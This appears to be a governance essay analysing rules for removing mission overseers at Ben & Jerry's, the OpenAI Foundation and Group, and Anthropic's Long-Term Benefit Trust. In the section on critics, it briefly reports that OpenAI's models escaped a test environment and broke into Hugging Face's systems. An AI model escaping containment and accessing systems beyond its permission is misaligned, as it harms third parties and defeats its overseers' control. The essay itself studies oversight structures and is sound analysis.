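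The rules also required directors to sign Magnum's code of conduct. Fried and Reiter report that the remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign. By late January 2026 six of the board's eight members had left, and the two who remained had ties to Magnum or Unilever, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026). Under the merger agreement, removing any of the six would have required a written request from four of them, but Magnum emptied all six seats without such a request.

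Magnum and Unilever argue that they amended the bylaws lawfully and that the directors became ineligible rather than being removed. They add that the directors did not challenge a 2022 change to the eligibility rules. The directors reply that the agreement barred the owner from removing them by any other route, and that the 2022 rules contained no term limit.

The strongest evidence for the directors' view is that the limit counted past service. A limit that counted only service from December 2025 would have removed nobody until 2034. A nine-year limit is not unusual in itself, and British guidance treats nine years on a board as a sign that a director may no longer be independent. California's rule about qualifications would have done little to protect the independent directors, because they served one-year terms and a new condition could have applied to each of them within a year.

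### The litigation in late 2026

On 21 August 2026 Kevin Castel, a federal judge in Manhattan, dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth. Stempel reports that Castel read the merger agreement to give the independent directors and the foundation no right to sue on the company's behalf, including over the appointment and removal of directors. Castel acknowledged that this limit was in tension with the board's authority, but held that the board's listed powers "do not include the right to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's" (Inklebarger, 2026, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*).

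The directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules, so the ruling did not decide whether the retroactive term limit was valid. Two claims about missed payments can also proceed, and Magnum has replaced Unilever as the main defendant.

Five days later Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and signalled that it would replace the foundation. Co-founder Ben Cohen said the company had appointed the directors improperly, while the company said it had followed the merger agreement, according to Wells-Spackman (2026), in *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*. Mittal had sued Unilever for defamation in March, and in September Magnum accused her of abusive behaviour and of fostering a toxic culture, as Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026) reports.

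The merger agreement had a strict removal rule but gave nobody on the board a clear right to enforce it on the company's behalf. A drafter should give that right to every overseer, including one who has just lost a seat, and require the company to pay the legal costs. The rules should also bar new appointments to a disputed seat until a court has ruled.

### Fried and Reiter's case against irremovable guardians

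Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School draw the opposite lesson from Ben & Jerry's, that the independent directors had too much protection. They use "guardians" to mean people who choose their own successors and can override investors for the sake of a mission. Guardians answer to nobody, and a goal such as benefiting humanity is too open-ended for anyone to reward them for achieving it. Critics usually expect guardians to give in to investors, but Fried and Reiter argue that guardians may also go too far, harming investors and defeating their own mission at once, an outcome they call "double trouble".

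The first example is Ben & Jerry's. The board's decision exposed Unilever to lawsuits, divestment and political criticism, and ended with Zinger, previously the licensee, owning the business. The second is OpenAI's failed dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023, which threatened to wipe out investors. Some of the most safety-minded researchers later left to start potential competitors.

Their third company is Anthropic, where a supermajority of stockholders can end the trust's power. Fried and Reiter call this right a "kill switch". They expect the threat of its use to deter the trust's directors from acting unreasonably, and suggest it may explain why Anthropic has avoided a similar crisis. They concede the right also makes the directors more likely to do too little for the mission.

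### What two failures can prove

The argument rests on three companies, only two of which had guardians whom investors could not remove. Both had a crisis, but two cases are too few to show reliably how often such arrangements fail. Even if only 22% of such arrangements failed, both of two would fail about one time in twenty. Ben & Jerry's also went two decades without an open conflict, and Anthropic's arrangement dates only from 2023.

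Fried and Reiter reasonably exclude companies such as Hershey and Novo Nordisk, whose controlling trust or foundation depends on the company's profits and so has little reason to override investors. But every company left in their sample has a built-in conflict, so the sample cannot show how much of the trouble came from protecting the guardians and how much from the conflict.

The evidence of harm to investors is uneven. Fried and Reiter cite a fall of almost $10 billion in Unilever's market value around the time of the 2021 announcement. But Unilever published disappointing results that week, and the headline of the news report Fried and Reiter cite attributes the fall to commodity prices. New York's pension fund, one of the investors that sold, held $111 million of Unilever's stock, less than a thousandth of the company's value.

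The claim that guardians defeated their own mission is stronger, but it doesn't show that they had too much protection. The Ben & Jerry's board failed because Unilever could transfer the Israeli business without the board's consent. A veto would have prevented this, although it might have prolonged the damage to Unilever. Fried and Reiter themselves suggest that the directors may not have understood the limits of their power. At OpenAI, the directors could not stop the staff from leaving.

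The supposedly irremovable guardians also lost their seats in both cases. Most of OpenAI's were gone within days, and Ben & Jerry's independent directors were gone within about four and a half years. Fried and Reiter reply that the legality of Magnum's changes is in dispute, and that everyone had treated the directors as unaccountable until then. Their reply is fair for the years before 2025, but it still leaves no example of guardians who went too far and kept their seats.

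Fried and Reiter's paper came out in May 2026, and scholars do not appear to have published a direct reply. An earlier article, *Social Mission Impossible* (2024), takes the opposite view of Ben & Jerry's and argues that the main danger is a parent company that nobody can restrain. Fried and Reiter disclose that Fried gave expert evidence in a private arbitration related to one of the disputes their paper covers.

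A more basic problem is that investors can use their right to end the arrangement just as easily against overseers who are right. If overseers delay a profitable model because it might help someone build a weapon, investors lose money at once, while most of the people the delay protects own no shares. Fried and Reiter expect investors not to use the right when humanity is really at risk, out of conviction or fear of public criticism. But overseers matter most when people disagree about whether the risk is real. The threat of termination may also change overseers' decisions without any vote, so outsiders would never learn that investors had used their power.

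A drafter can reduce this danger and keep some of the restraint by requiring investors to vote twice, a year apart, or by delaying the effect of their vote until the current overseers' terms end. Either rule would let investors end a failed arrangement, but not reverse a particular decision about a model in time to profit from it.

### Making the removal clause as hard to amend as to use

A clause that requires a large majority can fail if a smaller majority can repeal it, as happened in Hungary. Amending the constitution took two-thirds of parliament, but a clause from the 1990s required four-fifths to approve the rules for drafting a new one, so that no government could write it alone. After the 2010 election the governing parties had 263 of the 386 seats, which was five more than they needed for two-thirds but 46 short of four-fifths. They repealed the four-fifths clause by an ordinary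 amendment and in 2011 adopted a new constitution, which prepared the way for the judges' early retirement.

Amending a removal clause should be at least as hard as using it. If both take six of nine votes, a faction that can amend the clause already has the votes to remove an overseer without amending it. The same threshold has to cover every other clause that could be used to remove an overseer, including the amendment clause.

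| Clauses that take six votes out of nine to amend | What a faction of five can still do |
|---|---|
| Removal only | Add seats, shorten terms or change eligibility |
| Removal, board size, terms and eligibility | Lower the threshold for amendments, then change the rest |
| All of these, the body's powers and the amendment clause | Wait for an opponent to leave and appoint an ally, if five votes can fill a seat |

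There is a case for making amendments harder still, because a faction that briefly has six votes could lower the removal threshold to five and go on removing people after losing a member. Requiring seven votes for amendments would prevent this but would make honest mistakes harder to correct. Delaying each amendment for a year is a milder protection, because the faction may have lost its sixth vote by then and the others could reverse the change.

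Voting thresholds within the oversight body don't protect overseers if an outsider can amend the rules, as Magnum did. An outsider with that power should need the overseers' consent to use it. Delaware law gives holders of a special class of shares a similar protection by letting them vote as a class on any change to the certificate of incorporation that would adversely alter their shares' powers.

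A merger can change the rights of a class of shares without the class vote that such a change would otherwise require. In *Warner Communications v. Chris-Craft* (1989), the Delaware Court of Chancery held that a class had no such vote when a merger changed its rights. In *Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998), the Delaware Supreme Court reached the opposite result because the certificate covered changes "by merger, consolidation or otherwise". A trust or nonprofit that relies on special shares to appoint overseers needs those words in the certificate.

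## OpenAI's removal rules since its 2025 restructuring

OpenAI's nonprofit relies on special shares of this kind. On 28 October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, and renamed the nonprofit the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation received 26% of Group's ordinary stock, along with Class N shares that let it choose Group's directors.

OpenAI's first restructuring plan, announced in December 2024, would have given the nonprofit no more power over the business than any other minority stockholder. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise the nonprofit as a charity, dropped their objections only after OpenAI accepted a list of conditions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) lists California's conditions, and Delaware News (2025) summarises a very similar set for Delaware.

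Under the California agreement, the Foundation keeps control of Group as long as it holds the Class N shares, and only the Foundation's board can decide to give them up. Group needs the Foundation's written approval to issue more Class N shares, change its stated mission or sell the company. It also needs approval for any change to its certificate or bylaws that would disproportionately harm the Class N holder, "including by way of merger or otherwise". The merger wording closes the gap the Delaware courts found in *Warner*.

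The shares protect the Foundation's power over Group but not the people who exercise it. The table shows how many votes each removal takes if everyone votes. The figures for the Foundation are correct only if a simple majority still decides, as it did under the 2016 bylaws.

| Who loses the post | Who decides | Votes needed in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation director | Foundation board | 6 of 11 |
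| Safety committee member | Foundation board | 6 of 11 |
| Group director | Foundation board, using the Class N shares | 6 of 11 |
| Group director | Group's stockholders | Two-thirds of the votes, for at most 3 of 9 directors a year |
| Chief executive | Group's non-employee directors | 6 of 8 |

### Who sits on the two boards

According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation had eight directors at the restructuring, and all of them except Zico Kolter also joined Group's board. Nubank CEO David Vélez and BNY CEO Robin Vince joined both boards in July 2026 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). In September, Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board but not Group's. If nobody has left since, the Foundation has eleven directors, and nine of them make up Group's entire board.

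| Boards | Directors | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Sam Altman, Bret Taylor (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Nicole Seligman, David Vélez, Robin Vince | 9 |
| Foundation only | Zico Kolter, Paul Christiano | 2 |

Kolter is a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI in line with human interests. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The OpenAI Foundation says he will stay out of OpenAI matters and all model evaluations there. Both men attend Group's board meetings as non-voting observers.

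It is unclear whether Christiano's appointment meets one of California's conditions. The condition required "at least one current NFP director" (a director of the nonprofit), in addition to the safety committee's chair, to serve only on the Foundation's board within a year of the restructuring. If "current" refers to October 2025, Christiano doesn't qualify, and one of the seven original shared directors had to leave Group's board by 28 October 2026. OpenAI seems to have read the condition this way when it wrote that a second director would "transition" to the Foundation's board alone. If "current" means anyone in office at the deadline, Christiano's appointment meets the condition.

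The boards differ under the two readings because moving an existing director would have reduced the number of shared directors, whereas adding Christiano left it at nine.

### Removing a Foundation director

The agreement with California has no rule on removing Foundation directors, and OpenAI does not appear to have published the Foundation's current bylaws. The 2016 bylaws left the board "answerable only to itself", in the words of The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say over Sam Altman*. OpenAI may have changed the removal rule since then.

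If a simple majority still decides, six of the eleven directors can remove a colleague without giving a reason, or four if only the minimum of six attend. Altman can vote on removing the directors who oversee him.

The nine shared directors could remove Kolter or Christiano with three more votes than they need. A higher threshold would make little difference, because the nine could also meet a two-thirds threshold (eight of eleven votes) or a three-quarters one (nine). If one shared director had moved to the Foundation's board alone, the other eight could still have met a two-thirds threshold but not a three-quarters one. On the present board, a rule that also required a majority of the directors with no role at the company, excluding the director facing removal, would protect both men better, because neither could be removed without the other's agreement.

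### Removing an OpenAI Group director

California's agreement gives the Foundation's board "sole power and authority" to appoint Group's directors, but omits the word "sole" for removing them. Delaware's conditions make the same distinction. The reason is that Group's certificate of incorporation also lets stockholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), an assessment by campaigners who had opposed the first plan. The certificate bars stockholders other than the Foundation from removing more than a third of the board in any twelve months, or three directors on a board of nine.

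The Foundation's ordinary stock makes such a vote hard to win. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26% of Group, Microsoft held about 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. If every share has one vote and the Foundation votes no, a removal needs Microsoft's votes and about 84% of the remaining 47%. These stakes will have changed as OpenAI issued new stock, and the Foundation may also sell some of its own.

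Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, note that the Foundation could sell its entire 26% stake and still control Group's board through the Class N shares. They present this as a risk for investors, because a charity with no financial stake in the company could then choose its directors. But a sale would also make it easier for stockholders to remove the Foundation's directors, because the Foundation would no longer have any ordinary votes to cast against removal.

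Stockholders can't use their removal power to take control of the board, because the Foundation fills every seat they empty. They can still use it to punish directors, and Not For Private Gain raises the concern that they will remove those who seem too focused on the mission. A director who fears removal may vote more cautiously.

The Foundation's own power is much easier to use. Delaware law doesn't let the directors of a stock company remove one another, but Group's directors can avoid that rule because they all also sit on the Foundation's board. Six of them can meet as the Foundation's board and use its Class N shares to remove a seventh from Group's board. They could remove that person from the Foundation's board in the same way.

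### Dismissing the chief executive

Since October 2025, dismissing Altman has required the votes of two-thirds of OpenAI Group's non-employee directors instead of a simple majority of the nonprofit's board, according to David Schizer's analysis for Musk's lawyers. This account relies on a summary of the analysis that Shopifreaks, a newsletter for online sellers, drew from court documents, so the exact wording of the rule is uncertain.

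Schizer reportedly calculated that Altman needed the support of only two other directors to stay. The wording of the rule affects that number. Group then had seven directors, six of them non-employees. If the rule requires at least two-thirds of those six, four votes are enough to remove Altman, so he would have needed three supporters. Two would have been enough if the rule requires more than two-thirds, or if Schizer counted Altman among the voters.

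The first ambiguity does not affect today's board. Group has eight non-employee directors, and two-thirds of eight is 5.33, so a dismissal takes six votes whether the rule requires "at least" or "more than" two-thirds. The next table compares this with the old rule, applied to the Foundation's present board as if Altman voted.

| Rule | Eligible voters | Votes to dismiss | Votes to keep the chief executive |
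|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of the Foundation's board | 11 | 6 | 6 |
| Two-thirds of Group's non-employee directors | 8 | 6 | 3 |

The old and new rules both require six votes for dismissal, but under the new rule those votes must come from a smaller group of directors. It excludes Altman, which makes dismissal easier, but it also excludes Kolter and Christiano, the two directors with no seat on the company's board. To block a dismissal, Altman used to need five supporters besides himself and now needs three.

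The higher threshold for dismissing the chief executive is defensible because it makes another hurried dismissal by a narrow majority, like the one in 2023, less likely. But if the Foundation still removes its own directors by simple majority, dismissing the chief executive takes 75% of the eligible votes, while removing one of his overseers takes 55%. A drafter who wanted to protect the overseers would have made them at least as hard to remove as the chief executive.

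### Could the Foundation replace the directors first?

Under the public terms, a majority of the Foundation's board could bypass the two-thirds rule. Suppose Kolter, Christiano and four of the directors who sit on both boards want to dismiss Altman, and the other four non-employee directors want to keep him. The six are a majority of the Foundation's board, but only four of them can vote on Group's board, where dismissing him takes six votes.

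They could use the Class N shares to remove two of Altman's supporters from Group's board and appoint two people who favour dismissal. That would give them six of the eight non-employee votes. If they left the two seats empty, they would have four of six votes, which is enough if the rule requires at least two-thirds but not if it requires more than two-thirds. Kolter couldn't take either seat while he chaired the safety committee, but the new directors wouldn't have to come from the Foundation's board.

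The six could also appoint a Group board that was willing to repeal the two-thirds rule. That board might be able to repeal it by a simple majority, depending on how the rule can be amended. Group's bylaws or its contracts with investors may also restrict replacing the board for this purpose.

Even without such a restriction, this route is slower and more visible than a direct vote. The six would need to recruit candidates, which could alert Altman. He would also hear of any Foundation meeting, since he is entitled to attend. If the 2016 bylaws still allow members to act by written consent, six signatures could remove him from the Foundation's board first, much as four could have in 2023. But he would remain chief executive until Group's board acted, which would give him time to rally staff and investors.

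If Altman and five other Foundation directors feared that Group's board was about to dismiss him, they could use the same manoeuvre to protect him by replacing the Group directors who favoured his dismissal.

### The Safety and Security Committee

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation's board, not Group's. It can halt a model's release or require smaller steps to reduce its risks. The California agreement also required a contract between the Foundation and Group that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over Group's actions on safety and security. On such questions, the committee's members and Group's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests.

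The committee has used its power. Not For Private Gain (2026) recounts Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that its requests for more information had caused other delays, and that nobody had pushed back. This is direct evidence from the committee's leader, but he was describing his own committee's work, and the public doesn't know which models he meant.

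The Safety and Security Committee's members are much less protected than its powers. The agreement requires the chair to be a Foundation director who doesn't sit on Group's board, and named Kolter as the chair when the restructuring closed. It doesn't give him a fixed term or require cause to replace him. The Foundation's board could replace him with Christiano, a new Foundation-only director, or a shared director who resigned from Group's board.

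The condition applies only to the chair. The other seats can all go to members of Group's board, and the agreement doesn't bar the chief executive from serving again. Altman was a member when Kolter joined the committee in 2024, according to OpenAI's announcement at the time, but he left soon afterwards.

If the committee halted a model that Group's board wanted to release, the nine shared directors could replace enough committee members to reverse the decision without changing the committee's formal powers. This would be legally risky because Foundation directors owe their duties to the mission. A removed member or an attorney general could argue that the directors had acted for the company's benefit instead, but a court might not rule until after the release.

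If the board replaced Kolter as chair, he would lose a vote and the rights that the agreement gives the chair. The chair can attend all meetings of Group's board and its committees, and receives everything its directors receive, along with any further information they get about safety and security. OpenAI announced Christiano's observer role, but the agreement does not guarantee it.

### What the attorney general must be told

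The Foundation must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to:

- a change of control of Group;
- a change to the mission in Group's certificate;
- an amendment to the certificate that ends the Foundation's sole right to appoint Group's directors, or materially reduces the rights of the Class N shares in some other way;
- a move of either organisation's headquarters out of California.

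The Foundation can remove its own directors, Group's directors or members of the safety committee without telling the attorney general beforehand, and Group can dismiss its chief executive without doing so.

An amendment letting stockholders remove more than a third of Group's board in a year might require notice, because it would arguably reduce the rights of the Class N shares. The Foundation must also give advance notice of any material change to the safety committee's authority, although the agreement sets no number of days. Replacing the committee's members doesn't change its authority, so this requirement wouldn't apply. The list of changes that require notice also omits the Foundation's own bylaws, so its directors wouldn't have to give notice before making it easier to remove one another.

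Notice gives the attorney general time to investigate and sue, but no power to veto. The attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review a change that requires 21 days' notice. Other matters can be raised at regular meetings, for which members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available twice a year and senior Group staff every quarter, so the attorney general could learn of a removal months after it happened.

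The agreement lasts until both sides consent in writing to end it, and the San Francisco Superior Court hears any dispute. In response to a public records request, the attorney general's office told Aguilar and Bracy's coalition that it was still investigating OpenAI.

A short addition to the notice list would close most of this gap. It could require OpenAI to give 21 days' notice of any proposed removal of a Foundation director or committee member, with the reasons. In an emergency, OpenAI could suspend the person and give notice the same day. But an elected official would gain some influence over who oversees a private company, and might use it for political ends.

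### The critics and OpenAI's answer

Not For Private Gain called the outcome a substantial improvement on the first plan, but argued that the Foundation's power over Group's board would be "effectively meaningless" if the shared directors were loyal mainly to the company. In its September 2026 review, it added that Vélez and Vince both run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law scholar, also thinks the settlement is stronger than the earlier proposals, but she told Stokel-Walker that with so many shared directors, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

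The Foundation has its own financial reason to favour growth, because it holds a warrant that entitles it to more stock if Group's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the safety committee towards releasing models quickly. The Foundation would spend the money on charitable work, so its directors could sincerely believe that a faster release served the mission.

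OpenAI says the boards overlap so that the mission and commercial success advance together, and "to avoid fragmented governance". This is partly convincing, because directors who sit on both boards see the company's plans early and can act on them, while a separate Foundation board would depend on what the company chose to share. Two hostile boards could also paralyse the company. But the observer seats already let Kolter and Christiano attend the same meetings without making them responsible for the company's profits, so OpenAI could get much of this benefit with fewer shared directors.

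Christiano's appointment is the best evidence for OpenAI's side. The OpenAI Foundation described him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate, and said its governance was stronger with people who challenge prevailing assumptions. A board that wanted a compliant safety committee would probably not have chosen him. But his independence would be more secure if the colleagues he may have to oppose could not remove him by a simple majority.

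The critics also doubt that the committee has enough help. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to support its oversight of Group, and the committee's members are part-time. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation, but it isn't publicly known whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warning signs. If overseers aren't told about problems, they pose little threat to management, and management has no need to remove them.

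### What OpenAI has not published

Group's certificate of incorporation is on file in Delaware and runs to 30 pages, according to Donovan's *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*. Several other documents that decide who can remove whom, or what the overseers may do, do not appear to be public:

- the Foundation's current bylaws, including the threshold, quorum and recusal rules for removing a director;
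- the full text of the two-thirds rule for the chief executive, and the vote needed to change it;
- the board resolution of September 2024 that defines the safety committee's authority;
- the contract that gives the committee its approval right, and the definition of "safety and security" on which that right depends;
- the list of Group directors whom the board considers independent, and the standard it applies.

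The attorney general is entitled to a copy of the contract, but outsiders cannot check how strong it is. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish the contract's wording and the 2024 resolution in its first annual report on its mission, which was due around the first anniversary of the restructuring. It has also asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N shares and the committee's rights will survive a stock market listing, which OpenAI is considering for as early as 2027.

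## Anthropic's removal rules since its stock market listing

Anthropic listed on the stock market before OpenAI and had to publish much more about its governance to do so. The terms of its Long-Term Benefit Trust were still secret on 22 October 2026, according to *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article. Four days later, Anthropic filed its prospectus with 33 exhibits, including the trust agreement and the founders' agreement (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

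Five trustees choose most of Anthropic's seven directors, who run the company. Nobody appears to be both a trustee and a director, so the directors who approve a model don't also vote on removing the trustees, whereas at OpenAI the same people can do both.

| Who loses the seat | Who decides | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| One of the trust's four directors | The trustees, using the Class T share | 3 of 5, if a simple majority decides |
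| One of the other three directors | The founders, using the Class F share | 4 of 7, if each founder has one vote |
| A trustee at the end of a term | The trustees | 3 of 5 can refuse a new term |
| A trustee during a term | Whoever the trust agreement names | Set by the trust agreement |

### The trust's four directors

The trustees' Class T share carries all the votes for four board seats, so removing those directors depends on how the trustees vote among themselves. If a simple majority of trustees decides, three of them can replace all four directors at once. The new directors would be a majority of the board and could dismiss the chief executive, unless Anthropic's rules require a larger majority for that. At OpenAI, dismissing the chief executive takes six of eight votes.

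Under Delaware's rule for share classes, the founders and public shareholders cannot remove the trust's directors without cause. But according to the prospectus, the trust only "generally has the authority to elect and remove" them, which allows for exceptions.

The trust's directors could not remove Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, from the board before dismissing him as chief executive. OpenAI's directors probably used that order with Sam Altman in 2023. But directors of a stock company cannot expel one another, and Amodei holds one of the three seats outside the trust's control. The directors would normally have to dismiss him as chief executive at a meeting he could attend, and he would remain a director afterwards.

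The trustees' power over a particular model is indirect. Kevin Frazier, the legal scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, had seen no explicit mandate that the board decide whether to release a dangerous model. Trustees who objected to a release would have to persuade the directors or replace them.

The trustees do get some warning of other decisions. Before the listing, Anthropic had to notify the trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model or before a majority of its shares changed hands, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous writer's summary of the company's certificate of incorporation. An earlier version of the certificate gave the trust five calendar days' notice of such a share transfer, according to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (Stein-Perlman, 2024). Five days is very little time to recruit new directors, so the trustees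 would need to have candidates ready.

### An empty seat and the chief executive's casting vote

Jay Kreps, one of the trust's directors, resigned in May 2026, and the trust had not replaced him by 7 October. Later that month KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article about the prospectus, named only three of the trust's directors: the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, the Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and the former White House official Chris Liddell. If Kreps's seat was still empty at the listing, the trust's directors held only half of the filled seats.

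The certificate Anthropic adopted in September 2026 let the chief executive break ties on the board if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. The table assumes that the trust's directors all vote for a motion and everyone else votes against it.

| Motion | Seats filled | Vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay a model | 7 | 4–3 | The motion passes |
| Delay a model | 6 | 3–3 | The chief executive decides |
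| Dismiss the chief executive, who votes | 6 | 3–3 | The chief executive stays |
| Dismiss the chief executive, who abstains and isn't counted | 6 | 3–2 | The chief executive goes |

The trust left one seat empty for months, which gave Amodei the deciding vote on ordinary matters whenever the trust's directors disagreed with the rest of the board. No outsider had to remove anyone for this to happen. The trust could regain its majority by electing a fourth director.

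The chief executive's casting vote on the board may no longer apply, because Anthropic adopted a new certificate for the listing. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) relayed a report that employees would receive stock to break ties on some corporate issues, but stock carries votes in stockholders' decisions, not at board meetings. Filling the empty board seat would make the casting vote much less important in any case, since a board of seven ties only when someone is absent or abstains.

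### The three directors the founders elect

A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds the single Class F share. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to stockholders, including the election of the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. New stock cannot dilute that percentage, so public investors always split the other 49.9%.

If each founder has one vote, four of the seven can direct the Class F share and remove any of these three directors. They could remove Amodei from the board, but the trust could not. As founders leave, fewer votes are needed to direct the share, with three enough when five founders remain and two enough when three remain.

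If most of the founders can't agree, the Class F share votes in the same proportions as the public's Class A shares, as Lichtenberg explains. A serious dispute among the founders would therefore leave the decision to the holders of Class A shares. The founders would still have considerable influence, because they own about 240 million Class A shares each. Together they hold roughly a tenth of the company and, because Class N shares don't vote, more than a tenth of the Class A votes. Amodei also votes the shares of two charities under proxies that the charities cannot revoke.

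Under this rule, three founders cannot direct the share, but if one other founder abstains, they can stop the remaining three from directing it and take the dispute to the public. They would do this if they expected investors to agree with them, for example about a director who wanted to delay a profitable model.

The board's nominating committee gives the trust no extra protection. Because the trust controls most of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and doesn't need an independent nominating committee. It has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the committee.

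### When the founders have left

The Class F share ends once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. Lichtenberg calculates that founders can keep their say after parting with 98% of their shares, so the arrangement could last for decades.

After the share ends, Anthropic's board will become staggered, with three groups of similar size serving three-year terms. Public stockholders will then elect the three directors outside the trust's control, but probably not all in the same year. Under Delaware's default rule, they will also need cause to remove a director early.

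The change could also restrict the trust. If the three groups include its four directors, the trust will need cause to remove them early, unless the certificate preserves its power to remove them at will. Without that power, it might have to wait for three annual elections to replace all four. That would slow down both trustees who wanted to replace directors for ignoring a safety problem and a faction that had just captured the trust. The evidence on staggered boards is too mixed to show which effect matters more.

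Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, and thinks it looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. The four trustees in October 2026 were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Removal rules can keep trustees like these in office but can't give them the technical knowledge they all lack.

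### How one-year terms work

Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors in consultation with Anthropic. The trust agreement determines who can remove a trustee during a term, by what vote, and whether that trustee counts towards the total, so anyone auditing the trust has to check the agreement. Even a unanimity requirement would protect a trustee for a year at most, because the other trustees can decline to re-elect them when the term ends.

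Refusing a trustee a new term can also take fewer votes than removing one. A trustee who wants to stay needs a majority in favour, so opponents only have to prevent that majority. The next table compares this with a hypothetical removal rule of two-thirds of members in office. It assumes that reappointment takes a simple majority and that trustees leave when their terms end.

| Trustees in office | Votes to remove by two-thirds | Votes to block a new term if the trustee votes | Votes to block a new term if the trustee is left out |
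|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

A faction of three on a full trust can therefore replace each of its two opponents with an ally when that opponent's term ends. It would hold all five seats within a year without a removal vote. It could also replace the trust's four directors on the first day, because that takes only three votes.

If four trustees split two against two, neither pair can fill the fifth seat. When the first of the four terms ends, that trustee fails to win a majority for another term and leaves. The opposing pair then has two of the three remaining votes and can fill both empty seats with allies. If Anthropic's terms run from each trustee's appointment, they end at different times of year, so the order in which they end could decide who controls the trust. A rule that kept trustees in office until someone replaced them would prevent this.

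Short terms help a body that chooses its own members, because trustees can correct a bad appointment within months and without accusing anyone. But the annual vote also puts pressure on a trustee who is right about a dangerous model and has annoyed three colleagues. Longer, non-renewable terms would remove that pressure but keep bad trustees in office longer.

### Trustees who leave early

The trust has often had empty seats. Jason Matheny left in December 2023 and Paul Christiano, who has since joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, left in April 2024. Stein-Perlman complained that the trust hadn't replaced either of them.

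A more troubling departure came in August 2026, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, filled one of the trust's two vacancies in October, but Cuéllar's seat stayed empty.

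For about two months the trust had only three members, so two could have formed a majority if the agreement counts only members in office. During those months, Anthropic was preparing its listing and adopted its September certificate.

Cuéllar's move shows that Anthropic can offer an overseer a well-paid job, though nothing suggests that the company hired him to change the trust's votes. Trustees who hope for such an offer have a reason to stay on good terms with management. The ban on trustees holding a financial stake doesn't prevent them from earning one later. A ban on working for Anthropic for two years after leaving the trust would reduce the problem, but it would also deter some candidates and keep the company from hiring people who know it well during that time.

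### The old investor thresholds

Anthropic designed the trust in 2023 with what it called "failsafe" provisions, which let a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. The company didn't publish the size of that majority. Stein-Perlman obtained Anthropic's certificate of incorporation from the State of Delaware in 2024 and found in it the vote needed to amend its provisions on the trust.

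There were two ways to reach the threshold, and both became harder over time. The figures below come partly from Longterm Wiki, a database that uses a language model to check its entries.

| Period | Share of all voting power | Alternative route |
|---|---|---|
| At first | 75% | Majorities of the founders' stock and of preferred stock |
| Later | 85% | 75% of the founders' voting common stock, with further conditions |

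The stricter rule began a year after the trust's powers were fully phased in. The certificate set the end of the phase-in at eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, or May 2027 if that came first. Longterm Wiki's entries give both November 2024 and November 2025 as the start of the 85% threshold. The later date fits the certificate better, since the database dates the end of the phase-in to November 2024.

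Longterm Wiki records that the 75% figure left out non-voting preferred stock, so the percentages overstate how many investors had to agree. If 40% of a company's stock has no vote, 75% of the votes is only 45% of all the stock, and 85% is 51%. The founders' requirement on the alternative route became much harder to meet. If seven founders own equal amounts, a majority of their stock requires four of them, but 75% requires six.

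Amending the certificate also required the approval of three-quarters of the directors. On a full board of seven, that meant six votes, so at least three of the trust's four directors would have had to agree. Stein-Perlman thought this strongly protected the trust against changes to the certificate, but not necessarily against changes to the trust agreement.

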